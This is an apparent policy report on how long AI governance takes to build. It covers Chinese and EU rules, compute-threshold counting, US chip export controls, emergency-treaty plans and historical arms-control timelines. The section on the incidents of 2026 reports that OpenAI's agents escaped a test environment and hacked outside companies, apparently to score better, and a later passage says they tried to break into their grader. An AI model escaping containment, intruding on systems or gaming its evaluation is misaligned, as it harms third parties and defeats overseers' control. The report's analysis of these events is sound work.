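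The regulator could act quickly partly because it was willing to issue rules it expected to revise, which it called "interim" measures. After companies and scholars commented on the draft, it dropped a demand that developers guarantee the accuracy of their training data and exempted research that does not offer services to the public. Chinese companies know the text of these rules, whereas American developers' rivals and customers do not know the text of the White House framework. But the Chinese regulator has wide discretion in applying its rules.

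A general AI law has taken much longer. The State Council, China's cabinet, put a draft on its legislative plan in 2023, but the legislature has still not passed one. The legislature did add an article on AI to the Cybersecurity Law, and that article has been in force since January 2026. On 3 November 2026, China's economic planning agency announced that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to the Chinese news site ifeng. A law that covered the whole life cycle could include training, whereas the existing measures mainly cover services offered to the public and what those services produce.

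If China and the United States agreed on a limit for training runs, China could probably issue a binding measure within a year. The US president could issue an order sooner if an existing law allowed it. But China would have little reason to rely on a limit that the next president could cancel, so it would probably ask for an act of Congress. Congress might pass one in a few months if Republicans and Democrats wanted it as much as they wanted the permitting law, but the record on AI safety so far suggests it would take years.

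## How long do companies need to comply with rules on compute?

Once a government makes a rule on compute, companies have to work out whether it covers them, measure whatever it limits, keep records, send reports, let outsiders check their models and answer the regulator's questions. Some compliance is very fast. In June 2026, Anthropic switched off two models in an evening when the Commerce Department ordered it to. But setting up a system that counts operations or identifies customers takes months, and companies often can't finish it until officials explain what the rule means.

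Developers of general-purpose models had this problem in the European Union. They knew from August 2024 that their duties would start a year later. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) expl*ain* which models the duties cover and how to count operations, but they came out on 18 July 2025, fifteen days before the start. Companies had seen proposals in a consultation that spring, but the Commission changed one of the main thresholds afterwards.

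### Who has to do what

The Commission normally treats a model as general-purpose if it took more than 10<sup>23</sup> operations to train and can produce language or turn text into images or video. The developer must write technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. A weather model trained with as much compute is exempt because it can do only a narrow set of tasks. Above 10<sup>25</sup> operations, the law presumes that a model poses "systemic risk". Its developer must also test it for serious dangers, reduce them, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

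A developer has two weeks to notify the Commission, and that period can start before training does. Companies reserve chips well before a large run, so the Commission expects them to estimate its size before it begins. The notice gives the number of operations to two significant figures and explains how the company arrived at it. A developer can argue that its model is not among the most advanced, but it has to supply the evidence and comply while the Commission decides.

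### Counting the operations

For a standard language model, the European Commission accepts a simple approximation:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

C is the number of operations, P the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D the number of tokens in the training data. The 6 is there because each parameter takes part in about two operations when the model processes a token, a multiplication and an addition, and in about four more when the training software works out how to adjust it. For a model with 500 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, this gives

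6 × (5 × 10<sup>11</sup>) × (1.5 × 10<sup>13</sup>) = 4.5 × 10<sup>25</sup>.

That is four and a half times the EU threshold, but less than half of California's 10<sup>26</sup>.

A company can also calculate compute from its hardware, by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that peak they achieved. Nvidia's H100 has a peak of about 9.9 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations per second. At half that speed, which the Commission assumes in one of its examples, 20,000 H100s would need about 53 days for this training run and would pass the EU threshold on the twelfth day. If the chips averaged only 40 percent of their peak, they would do 3.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations in that time. A company with good records can check one method against the other.

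### Why two honest companies could get different answers

The Commission allows an error of 30 percent, so a developer that reports 8 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations may have used slightly more than 10<sup>25</sup> without doing anything wrong.

The model's design can matter much more. The formula is for "dense" models, which use all their parameters for each token. Many recent models are "mixtures of experts", which use only some of their parameters for each token. If the model in the example used 50 billion of its 500 billion parameters for each token, training it would take about 4.5 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, which is below the EU threshold.

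Reinforcement learning complicates the count further, because the model attempts its practice tasks a huge number of times. The Commission wants developers to count all computing that directly changes the model or generates private training data, including data they throw away. On that reading, failed attempts count too. Generating text takes about two operations per parameter per token, so a dense model with 500 billion parameters would use 10<sup>25</sup> operations just to write 10 trillion tokens of attempts. But developers may leave out the computing they use to train a separate model that scores the attempts, or to test the finished product. They need logs that record the purpose of each job, because a test and a training attempt can involve much the same computation.

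A company that modifies someone else's model normally takes on the developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27*. If the company doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, the cutoff is a third of the relevant threshold. A company could therefore use 1.4 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations to modify the model in the example, more than the EU threshold, without taking on those duties. The Commission also doesn't count the compute used to train a "parent" model whose answers a developer uses to teach a smaller one, which is one of the loopholes that Ansari describes.

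The threshold is also out of date. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that tens of models would probably cross it in the coming months. The Commission had listed a review of the threshold among its priorities for the year but had not committed to changing it, despite calls from experts and EU governments to do so. A higher threshold would spare companies well behind the leaders, but it would also make it easier for an efficient developer to build a very capable model without notifying anyone.

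### The code of practice

The AI Act requires developers to assess and reduce systemic risks but doesn't specify how. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI describes how they can do this. Thirteen independent experts wrote it, with advice from companies and campaign groups. The code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't follow it has to show in some other way that it is obeying the law.

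| Step | Date | Time since first draft |
|---|---|---|
| First draft | 14 November 2024 | – |
| Final text | 10 July 2025 | 8 months |
| Duties begin | 2 August 2025 | 9 months |
| Commission can enforce them | 2 August 2026 | 1 year 9 months |
| First formal requests for information | 24 August 2026 | 1 year 9 months |

The final text was more than two months late, so companies had about three weeks to read it before their duties began. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed. Elon Musk's xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*).

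Complying with the code is harder than signing it. According to the AI Futures blog, whose writers forecast the development of AI, signatories must write detailed scenarios for four kinds of danger: cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control over the AI, and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. They must also have qualified outsiders evaluate each leading model, put named people in charge of the risks, and forecast when their models will reach the next level of danger. When the code came out, no company was publicly known to have done such formal risk modelling for all four categories. The outside evaluators were not ready either, and the Commission said it would take into account that their methods might be inconsistent at first.

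In the year before it could impose fines, the Commission's AI Office held informal talks with companies about their safety practices. It sent its first formal requests for information three weeks after its powers began, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Some requests covered security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models already in use. Others went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a proper summary of their training data nor taken part in the informal talks, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. A few of these companies may have had a good excuse, because models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Still, many companies seem to have done nothing during the year without fines.

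The regulator was also short of staff. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when enforcement began, roughly one for each company that received a request. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* gives a similar figure for everyone at the Office who works on AI safety. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommends at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. With so few staff, the Office has to rely heavily on what companies tell it, although a false answer can cost them up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover.

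### Why the technical standards took longer

The EU postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems because the technical standards were late, and companies that make these systems are still waiting for them. These harmonised standards turn a legal phrase such as "appropriate accuracy" into something an engineer can test, and a company that follows them can presume that it complies with the law. The Commission wanted them by April 2025. In May 2026, Mondaq's *EU AI Act Omnibus Deal Reached* (2026) predicted that the full set would not be ready until late that year.

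The code took eight months to draft, and the standards have taken more than three years since the Commission asked for them. Thirteen experts can settle a disputed paragraph among themselves, whereas a European standard needs broad agreement among national standards bodies and participating industries. The code was also quicker to write because it leaves the hardest details open. It requires evaluations to be "at least state-of-the-art", which can keep up with the technology but doesn't specify which test an engineer should run.

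On 27 November 2026, the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the drafting of the AI standards more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). More transparency may increase trust in the standards, but it is unlikely to speed up the drafting.

### American chip controls

The American government has regulated compute mostly through export controls. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) first restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in autumn 2022. By November, Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, a version of its A100 with slower connections between chips, which kept it just under the limit. BIS did not close this gap until October 2023. It corrected "inadvertent errors" in the new rules six months later, according to Visual Compliance's *Implementation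 of Additional Export Controls* (2024), and revised the controls again in December 2024.

In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued its most ambitious export controls on AI, the AI Diffusion Rule. It divided the world into tiers of countries, required licences to export advanced chips almost anywhere, and restricted exports of the weights (the learned parameters) of the most capable closed models. The rule formally took effect on 13 January, but companies had until 15 May to comply with most of it (Hogan Lovells, *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors*, 2025). Some data-centre operators had until January 2026 to meet security requirements.

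Two days before the May deadline, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, but it did not formally repeal the rule for another eighteen months. Some companies had spent four months preparing, and much of their effort was wasted. Those that had waited lost nothing, so companies will probably be less willing to prepare early the next time a government asks them to.

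In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for certain chips going to China. In March, the Commerce Department withdrew a draft rule that would have required US approval to export AI chips to any country, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026).

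Large sellers have adjusted quickly to each rule change, but the chips have kept reaching China. Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access* reports that restricted Nvidia Blackwell Ultra chips turned up in a data centre used by China Telecom. The government can also be slow. Senator Maria Cantwell has asked why the Commerce Department did not act on a classified warning in May 2026 about Megaspeed, the Nvidia customer suspected of smuggling (UA.News' *US tightens controls on AI technology exports*). So a manufacturer can obey an export rule within weeks, but four years have not been enough to make the rules work across all the resellers and data centres that handle the chips.

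### Who is renting the chips?

A company that can't buy chips can rent them, so a limit on training runs would work only if cloud providers knew their customers. On 19 January 2021, President Trump ordered a rule that would make American cloud providers verify the identity of foreign customers. President Biden extended the plan in October 2023 to foreign resellers and to the training of large AI models, and the Commerce Department published a proposed rule in January 2024, according to Arnold & Porter's *Dept of Commerce Proposes Rule on IaaS* (2024).

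Other industries already have to check their customers in similar ways. But in March 2025, more than four years after the first order, AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* page still described the rule as a proposal. By then Trump had revoked the Biden order that was the basis for the part of the rule about AI training. Officials already had other industries' checks to copy, so most of those four years were probably waiting time.

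In November 2026 the government dealt with part of the problem through export controls instead. BIS had maintained since 2009 that renting out computing power was not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 for a bill that would let BIS control such rentals, but the Senate has not passed it. BIS had supported the bill, apparently because it believed it needed the new power, as WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out. BIS then issued a rule anyway, which may leave it open to a legal challenge.

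The new rule took effect on 19 November, three or four days after BIS released it. Anyone who supplies advanced American chips to a data centre now needs a licence if they know the data centre will give companies from China or certain other countries more than a set amount of computing power. The limit equals about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). At half their peak speed, that many chips would need about ten months to reach the EU's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> operations, so the American rule covers much smaller customers.

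Suppliers must find out who a data centre's customers are and who owns them. If the operator can't or won't say, suppliers must treat this as a warning sign and resolve it before shipping anything (National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026)). Data centres that already served such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) notes that BIS has not explained what happens to an operator that applies but gets no licence in time. Companies can comment on the rule until 19 January 2027, two months after it took effect.

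### How much notice is enough?

Industry has some good arguments for long transition periods. According to Wise's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026), cloud companies have built their compliance systems for nearly twenty years on the understanding that they were not exporting anything. Many are also small. Most members of the Internet Infrastructure Coalition, which commented on the customer-identification proposal, are small or medium-sized businesses, and few of those are likely to have a large compliance department. Sudden rules can also stop legitimate trade. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) warns that chip designers based in some countries outside America's main alliances, including Israel, face immediate disruption unless BIS has already approved them.

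Companies can't meet some duties quickly, however much they spend. A developer that kept no record of its training data three years ago can't create one now. The Commission accepts this and does not require developers to retrain older models when that is impossible.

But companies have repeatedly moved faster than they said they could, or than the law required, when sales were at stake. Nvidia had a chip that met the 2022 limits, the A800, on the market within about three months of learning that it needed licences. Early in November 2026, before the rule on remote access came out, it told data-centre operators that at least 51 percent of their business had to come from non-Chinese companies. Most of the leading developers signed the EU code within weeks of its publication. These quick responses didn't necessarily achieve what the rules were meant to achieve. The A800 complied with the limits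 but still gave Chinese developers a very capable chip, and signing the code didn't show that a developer had assessed its risks.

Commercial pressure works only while a company needs the market. The AI Futures blog predicts that developers will keep more of their best models for internal use as AI gets better at AI research. They would then have less to sell in Europe, so the threat of losing access would matter less. A limit on training runs has to apply even to models that are never sold, so it would need a sanction that doesn't depend on sales, such as cutting off the supply of chips.

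For the imagined rule, transition periods should depend on the task. The leading developers could probably report planned training runs within a month, since EU law already makes them count the operations used in training. Large cloud providers might need three to six months to identify their biggest customers, and smaller ones perhaps a year, though those with too few chips for a large run could be exempt. The safety test would take longest because, even with an agreed method, developers would have to find outside evaluators and give them secure access to the model, which could easily take a year the first time.

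These figures are rough guesses and assume that companies know exactly what to do from the first day. If governments published the counting method, the forms and the test while parliaments were still ratifying the treaty, companies could do most of the work before the treaty took effect. Because the Diffusion Rule was cancelled after a change of administration, companies would also want some assurance that the next administration would not cancel the treaty.

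## Can governance be built much faster in a crisis?

Most of the lead times so far come from governments that were in no hurry. Jeremie and Edouard Harris, whose firm Gladstone AI wrote a risk assessment for the American government in 2024, think fear would make governments act faster. In *“AI Chernobyl” Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, an interview with Shapira, they predict that a rogue AI will eventually kill people on a large scale, for example by cutting off electricity to 93 million people for a month. They expect President Trump to then deal directly with President Xi, without a treaty, because that would have to get through the Senate. Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* similarly argues that shocks have often done more than years of debate to get governments to control a new technology.

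The most detailed plan for an emergency deal dates from September 2026. It is modeled on the Cuban Missile Crisis rather than the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In that crisis, in October 1962, President Kennedy and about fifteen advisers had thirteen days and incomplete information. The plan starts when a president concludes that AI companies are close to recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds more capable successors with little human help, and that people might lose control of the result.

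A scramble of two to four weeks follows. The president gets the leading American developers to sign a charter that sets out what they will not do and how they will check on one another, and offers China a deal. The two governments reach an interim agreement, meant to gain about three months, that strictly limits the few data centres large enough for the most dangerous training runs. The agreement relies mainly on executive powers, and is checked by inspectors, satellites and spies because officials already trust them. Meanwhile, governments spend heavily on better verification, and a durable agreement that involves Congress and other countries later replaces the interim one.

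The plan's supporters think the United States could start slowing down before China joined, because they guess that Chinese developers would need 10 to 14 months to catch up with American developers that had stopped. They also count fewer than 100 people working seriously on AI verification today and expect a crisis to multiply that number by a hundred or more. So they conclude that much of the advanced research, such as cryptographic proofs of how a developer trained a model, can wait until the funding arrives.

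### Four fast treaties

Four well-known treaties show how quickly governments can finish once they want to, and also how much they had done beforehand.

| Treaty | Decisive talks | From signature or adoption to entry into force | Earlier negotiation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban Treaty | 11 days, July 1963 | 2 months | 4 years 8 months, from October 1958 |
| Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer | 9 months, to September 1987 | 15 months | 4 years 11 months, from January 1982 |
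| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty | 9 months, to December 1987 | 6 months | 5 years 3 months, from November 1981 |
| New START | 11 months, to April 2010 | 10 months | Almost 27 years, from June 1982 |

The Partial Test Ban Treaty is the best evidence that governance can be built much faster in a crisis. The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* says that Soviet-American nuclear talks had achieved nothing substantive before the Cuban Missile Crisis. Within nine months of the crisis, the two countries had signed the test ban and an agreement on a hotline between their capitals. The ban came into force within a year of the crisis.

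The negotiators in Moscow already had a draft treaty, which Britain and the United States had presented in August 1962, two months before the Cuban missile crisis. It banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The negotiators also had a way to check compliance, since American aircraft had picked up fallout from the first Soviet bomb in 1949. But the view that a crisis can speed up governance still holds up fairly well. Most of the earlier negotiation was a deadlock over inspections, which a partial ban didn't need, and President Eisenhower had proposed an atmospheric ban as early as April 1959. Most of the work was done by then, and the years that followed were spent waiting.

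The treaty was quick partly because it avoided the hard problem of verifying underground tests. It banned only the tests that other countries could detect from a distance, as The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* points out. Most of the nuclear tests in history took place underground after 1963.

In May 1985, British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. The discovery prompted states to adopt the Montreal Protocol, which limits the gases that damage ozone, 28 months later. Scientists had been warning about the gases since 1974. States had also agreed on a framework convention two months before the discovery was published, so the negotiators already had a forum, a set of definitions and a procedure for adding protocols. The protocol at first required only a 50 percent cut in the main gases, but it let the parties tighten that limit without ratifying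 a new treaty, which made it less risky to act quickly. They agreed on a complete phase-out in 1990.

The INF Treaty, which abolished a whole class of American and Soviet missiles, became possible in February 1987, when Mikhail Gorbachev stopped insisting that it be part of a wider deal. The two sides had been arguing about these missiles since 1981, with a break of fifteen months. The United States set up an inspection agency in January 1988, and its teams began work in the Soviet Union that July. The chemical weapons inspectorate, by comparison, needed four years. The INF agency could borrow Russian-speaking officers from the armed forces, and missiles are large objects that inspectors can count and measure. New equipment took longer, and an X-ray scanner for checking what left a missile factory at Votkinsk did not start working until early 1990.

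New START should have been the easiest of the four. American and Russian inspectors had been visiting each other's bases since 1995 under an earlier treaty, START, which both governments knew would expire in December 2009. The negotiators reused many of START's definitions and procedures and still missed the deadline. The two presidents promised to continue in the spirit of the old treaty, but inspections stopped for sixteen months.

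In each case, the final negotiators could draw on earlier work. An AI agreement may not need five years of talks first, because much of that time was spent in deadlock. But the United States and China have much less to draw on. Before 2026 they had held only one official dialogue on AI, in May 2024, and neither has ever inspected the other's data centres.

The Chernobyl reactor exploded on 26 April 1986. Exactly five months later, governments adopted two conventions, one on early notification of nuclear accidents and one on assistance after them. The first was in force by the end of October. The IAEA had already published guidelines on both subjects in 1984 and 1985. Neither convention made reactors safer, and governments did not adopt a binding convention on the safety of nuclear plants until 1994. It took effect in 1996. After a comparable AI disaster, governments might likewise agree within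 months on a duty to report incidents, but take much longer to agree on limits on training.

### How long an interim agreement has to last

The Cuban missile crisis ended with a deal that both sides checked by familiar means. The Soviet Union agreed that UN inspectors could confirm the removal of its missiles, but Fidel Castro refused to let them into Cuba. The United States relied instead on aerial photographs and on Soviet ships uncovering the missiles on deck.

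AI development is harder to monitor from photographs, because a data centre looks the same from outside whatever its chips are computing. Inspectors inside the building could use crude tests, such as checking for the very fast cabling that a large training run needs between racks of chips. They could do this without learning anything about the company's models. If such cabling were banned, the chips could still run smaller experiments to find better algorithms, so the ban would slow development without stopping it.

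The plan's larger weakness is its three-month timeline. Interim agreements tend to last longer than intended. In November 2013, Iran and six major powers agreed to limit Iran's nuclear programme for six months while they negotiated a full settlement. They had to extend the deal repeatedly and reached the settlement only in July 2015, almost twenty months later, even though IAEA inspectors were already working in Iran.

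An earlier interim agreement shows what can happen if no lasting deal follows. In May 1972, after two and a half years of talks, the United States and the Soviet Union froze their numbers of long-range missile launchers for five years. They could count launchers by satellite but not the warheads inside each missile, so the agreement did not limit warheads, and both countries fitted more of them to each missile. The Senate never voted on the successor treaty, SALT II.

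An interim agreement on AI would have to last until governments could verify a less crude one. Harack and colleagues allowed five years of serious effort to reach that point. If an emergency programme could get there in two, governments would still have to renew a three-month deal seven times, with developers losing money throughout and each side watching for signs that the other was cheating.

The danger at the end of the deal would also grow. If companies kept buying chips during the halt, and the world's computing capacity kept growing 3.3-fold a year, it would be about a third larger after three months and about eleven times as large after two years. Developers could then make up for lost time very fast when the halt ended. The plan's supporters recognise this problem and list a limit on chip stockpiling among the questions a president would have to settle.

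Negotiators in a hurry may also accept bad terms. In *Aviate, Navigate, Communicate*, Dean describes having worried for some time that policymakers would panic after a vivid enough incident and demand much stricter rules than necessary. R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* recommends talking to China but opposes enforceable limits on American companies, because rivals could use them to catch up. An agreement that expires unless governments renew it would address some of these worries. But it would also let whichever side had more to gain from ending the halt walk away every three months.

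### Which preparations can wait?

Supporters of the emergency plan do not think governments can improvise all of it. They want these things ready before the crisis:

- ways for chips to prove what software they are running, provided officials already know and trust them;
- accounts of where chips have gone, based on export and supply records;
- satellite and heat monitoring of data centres, and agreed procedures for inspections;
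- a clear view of what each government would do if the talks failed, and what the United States could offer or threaten;
- conditions for ending the halt, and a decision on who may end it;
- a briefing paper for the first emergency meeting at the White House.

They suggest offering large prizes to attract people from intelligence, arms control and hardware design, most of whom have never worked on AI. The list is sensible, and much of it is cheap. Several items, such as inspection procedures and chip records, would also be useful for a treaty negotiated more slowly.

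The argument that the rest can wait is weaker. It sorts research by when governments would use it, with too little regard for how long each part takes. Making and packaging a chip can take 26 weeks, twice the length of the interim agreement, and designing it takes years more. The chemical weapons inspectors trained for 20 weeks. An emergency budget would let governments do more of this work at once but would barely shorten any single step.

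Experts are scarce as well. If each of today's 100 specialists could train three newcomers every six months, and the newcomers then did the same, the field would need about twenty months to reach 10,000. Chip engineers and former weapons inspectors would learn faster, but someone would still have to explain the problem to them.

The plan compares its verification programme to Operation Warp Speed, the American effort to develop Covid-19 vaccines, which began in May 2020. Regulators authorised the first vaccine that December. But researchers had worked out in 2005 how to stop the immune system from reacting so strongly to synthetic mRNA, the molecule in the first two vaccines, and by 2017 they had found a way to stabilise the coronavirus protein that those vaccines copy. Operation Warp Speed paid for trials and factories, but without the earlier research there would have been much less to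 test and manufacture.

Both sides of the argument accept that officials will not trust complicated new equipment in an emergency. The plan's supporters conclude that specialists should not spend time on it now, but one could equally conclude that officials should get to know it now. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting the size of underground nuclear tests, but the US government doubted that seismic readings were accurate enough to enforce it. In 1988 each country measured an explosion at the other's test site. They agreed on verification rules in June 1990, and the treaty took effect that December, sixteen years after it was signed. A joint trial at an empty data centre could start the same process for AI without committing anyone to a treaty.

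Governments also need a clear counterpart to talk to in other governments. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* finds that China has at least eight ministries, agencies and other bodies with a stake in the subject, but none clearly empowered to judge the risks of advanced AI. In the United States, several agencies want to lead the testing. Asia Society expects talks between the two countries to take at least one to two years, and does not expect them to end in a single arms-control treaty.

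Even people who favour a quick deal say the tools are missing. The Harris brothers told Shapira that the United States cannot yet verify with confidence that China has stopped. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues at the Institute for Progress say they think their preferred way of slowing AI research cannot be used unless preparation starts now. They are unsure whether slowing it would do more good than harm, so they recommend steps that would be worth taking either way.

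The plan also works only if the warning comes before the damage. In 1962 the Americans found the missile sites while Soviet crews were still building them. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, thinks a swarm of AI agents could try to overthrow a government as early as 2027. Christiano, who used to lead safety work at the American government's AI testing body, would probably slow development now, until there are adequate ways to slow it later. If Christiano is right about the speed, two to four weeks might be too long.

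The hundred or so people now in the field can reasonably prioritize the first weeks of a crisis. But postponing chip features and joint trials with China would be a mistake, because both take years regardless of budget. Purely mathematical or software work can more safely wait for funding.

### The fast AI agreements of 2026

Governments did conclude one AI treaty quickly in 2026. China proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) on 26 July 2025 (CGTN, 2026). Twenty-nine countries, including Russia, Brazil and Serbia, signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026 (Stan, *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*, 2026). Others, including Iran and Vietnam, signed later, bringing the total to 38. China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November (Xinhua, *China passes law against cross-border corruption*, 2026). It was the first to do so, according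 to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026). The Russian government accepted the agreement later that month.

WAICO went from proposal to signature in less than a year, and its agreement needs only three ratifications to enter into force. The Russian site Klerk gives 26 November as the date the agreement takes effect, but that seems to be the date of Russia's decree.

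Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, reviewed the agreement article by article. The agreement covers only civilian AI. Members are to share technology and training, coordinate their standards and match countries that need AI services with countries that supply them. None of the functions he lists is to limit training or inspect data centres. The chair's powers, the financial rules and much of the detail on contributions are left to a council of all the members. The threshold for entry into force is also low. If only three states ratified, two of them would be enough for a quorum.

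Magliveras thinks WAICO might later adopt binding principles without a new treaty. That would be a fast way to make rules, but the rules would bind only WAICO's members, which do not include the United States. China proposed the organisation, hosts it and keeps the treaty documents, so China never had to negotiate the text with its main rival.

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security needed no ratification. Six governments, including France and Canada, signed it on 9 November 2026 along with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The signatories promised to warn one another about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate", according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*. They set no deadlines and no common limit on risk. The American and Chinese governments did not sign, nor did Google or Meta.

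Both agreements were quick because they left out the parts that take longest. Neither includes both the American and Chinese governments, and neither sets a limit that would need to be verified. They could still be useful later, because an organisation with a staff and a meeting room, or a working channel for incident reports, would not have to be set up during an emergency.

### Did the incidents of 2026 produce binding rules?

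The year's events partly tested the idea that scares produce agreements. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* traces them from Anthropic's announcement of Mythos on 7 April. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a test environment and hacked at least two outside companies, apparently to score better on the test. Sam Altman said OpenAI had paused its training as a result, and employees of the leading companies petitioned Washington for the means to slow development.

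In September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for outside evaluators inside every leading developer, an antitrust waiver so that companies could agree on limits, and an attempt to coordinate with China. The heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the proposal within 48 hours, according to The New Indian Express. President Trump rejected it almost as quickly. Common Dreams' *Trump Stupidity and Recklessness vs Superintelligence*, a hostile opinion piece, quotes him as saying that AI needed no control except a strong, smart president, and reports that Vice President Vance compared the companies' request for regulation to a Trojan horse. Before Xi landed in the United States later that month, it was already clear that there would be no AI truce (Kennedy (2026), in *How 2026 AI race compares to 1962 Cuban Missile Crisis*).

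By early December, the incidents had not led to any binding limit on developing advanced AI, either in American federal law or between countries. The strictest measure of the year, the June order that took two Anthropic models out of use, came before OpenAI's disclosure and lasted less than three weeks. Republican senators blocked the two safety bills that followed the incidents. California's September laws deal with who may evaluate and audit AI, and don't restrict what developers train. The United States and China agreed only to warn each other about serious incidents, an agreement similar to the first convention after Chernobyl.

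A *Foreign Affairs* essay, as summarised by the Azerbaijani site Minval, argues that the incidents were unlikely to create lasting pressure for oversight because they were remote from most people's lives and did no large-scale damage. The Harris brothers would agree, since they expect a deal only after many deaths. On this view, what happened in 2026 is weak evidence of what a real catastrophe would do.

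Alarm among experts and company leaders is not enough when the president is unconvinced. In 1962, Kennedy and Khrushchev both believed they might be days from nuclear war. The Council on Foreign Relations says China has never been through such a crisis with a rival, and thinks this is one reason its leaders distrust arms control. If an AI disaster frightened only the American or only the Chinese government, the other might see a chance to pull ahead.

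### Could AI do the work faster?

AI might shorten the working time in a way that was not possible in 1963. Verification needs a lot of software, and people have to test that software by attacking it before a hostile government does. AI is already good at both writing software and attacking it. Fist and colleagues describe it as superhuman at many aspects of software development and cybersecurity, and Anthropic disclosed in June that its Claude models were writing more than 80 percent of its internal code.

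How much time this would save depends on the share of the work that AI can speed up. If a project would take T<sub>0</sub> months without AI, and AI does a share p of it s times as fast, the project takes

T = T<sub>0</sub> × [(1 − p) + p / s]

If AI did half of the work ten times as fast, the five years (60 months) that Harack and colleagues allowed would fall to 33 months. A hundredfold speedup on that half would save less than three months more. If AI could instead do 80 percent of the work ten times as fast, the total would be about 17 months. Nobody has measured what share of the work on verification AI could speed up. AI helps least with manufacturing, installation and winning a rival's trust.

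AI could also ease the problem of trust a little. A computer can check a mathematical proof that a program meets its specification, so the Chinese and American governments could each use a program written by the other's AI without having to trust that AI. They would still have to agree on the specification and trust the hardware that runs the program.

The evidence on drafting is mostly indirect. Within hours, AI can translate a treaty, compare it with national laws and look for loopholes. That might have saved some of the months that lawyers and translators spent on the EU's AI Act. It would not have helped the delegates in Geneva who argued until 3:30 a.m. about the word "negotiate".

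Relying on AI to build the equipment for checking AI is also awkward. The agents in OpenAI's July incident tried to break into the program that was grading them. Governments would want their own engineers to review any inspection software written by such systems, and that review would take up part of the time saved.

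## When does the work have to start?

Governments have to start building a rule no later than the date they need it minus the length of the critical path. For a treaty on large training runs, the work has three branches.

| Branch | Illustrative length | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiation and ratification | 5 years | About three years from mandate to adoption, then two to ratify |
| Verification research and installation | 5 years | The period of serious effort that Harack and colleagues assumed |
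| Legislation and compliance | 6.5 years | The EU's rules on high-risk AI, from proposal to enforcement |

The work takes 6.5 years if all three branches run in parallel, because the longest branch takes that long, and 16.5 years (5 + 5 + 6.5) if each branch waits for the one before. To have the rule working by January 2032, governments would have had to start in mid-2025 with parallel work, or in mid-2015 with sequential work. If they start in January 2027, the rule will be working in mid-2033 with parallel work, or in mid-2043 with sequential work.

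The true figure is probably in between, because the branches depend on one another. If legislators waited for the treaty's final text before starting on national laws, the path would take 3 + 6.5 = 9.5 years. They could avoid much of that delay by working from a draft.

Speeding up the longest branch helps only until another branch becomes the longest. The EU's rules on general-purpose models took three years and eight months to become enforceable. Making a law enforceable that quickly would cut the total from 6.5 years to 5. Governments would have to speed up both diplomacy and verification to get below 5.

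### When might transformative AI arrive?

Forecasters disagree by more than twenty years. They also forecast different things, none of them quite the same as transformative AI.

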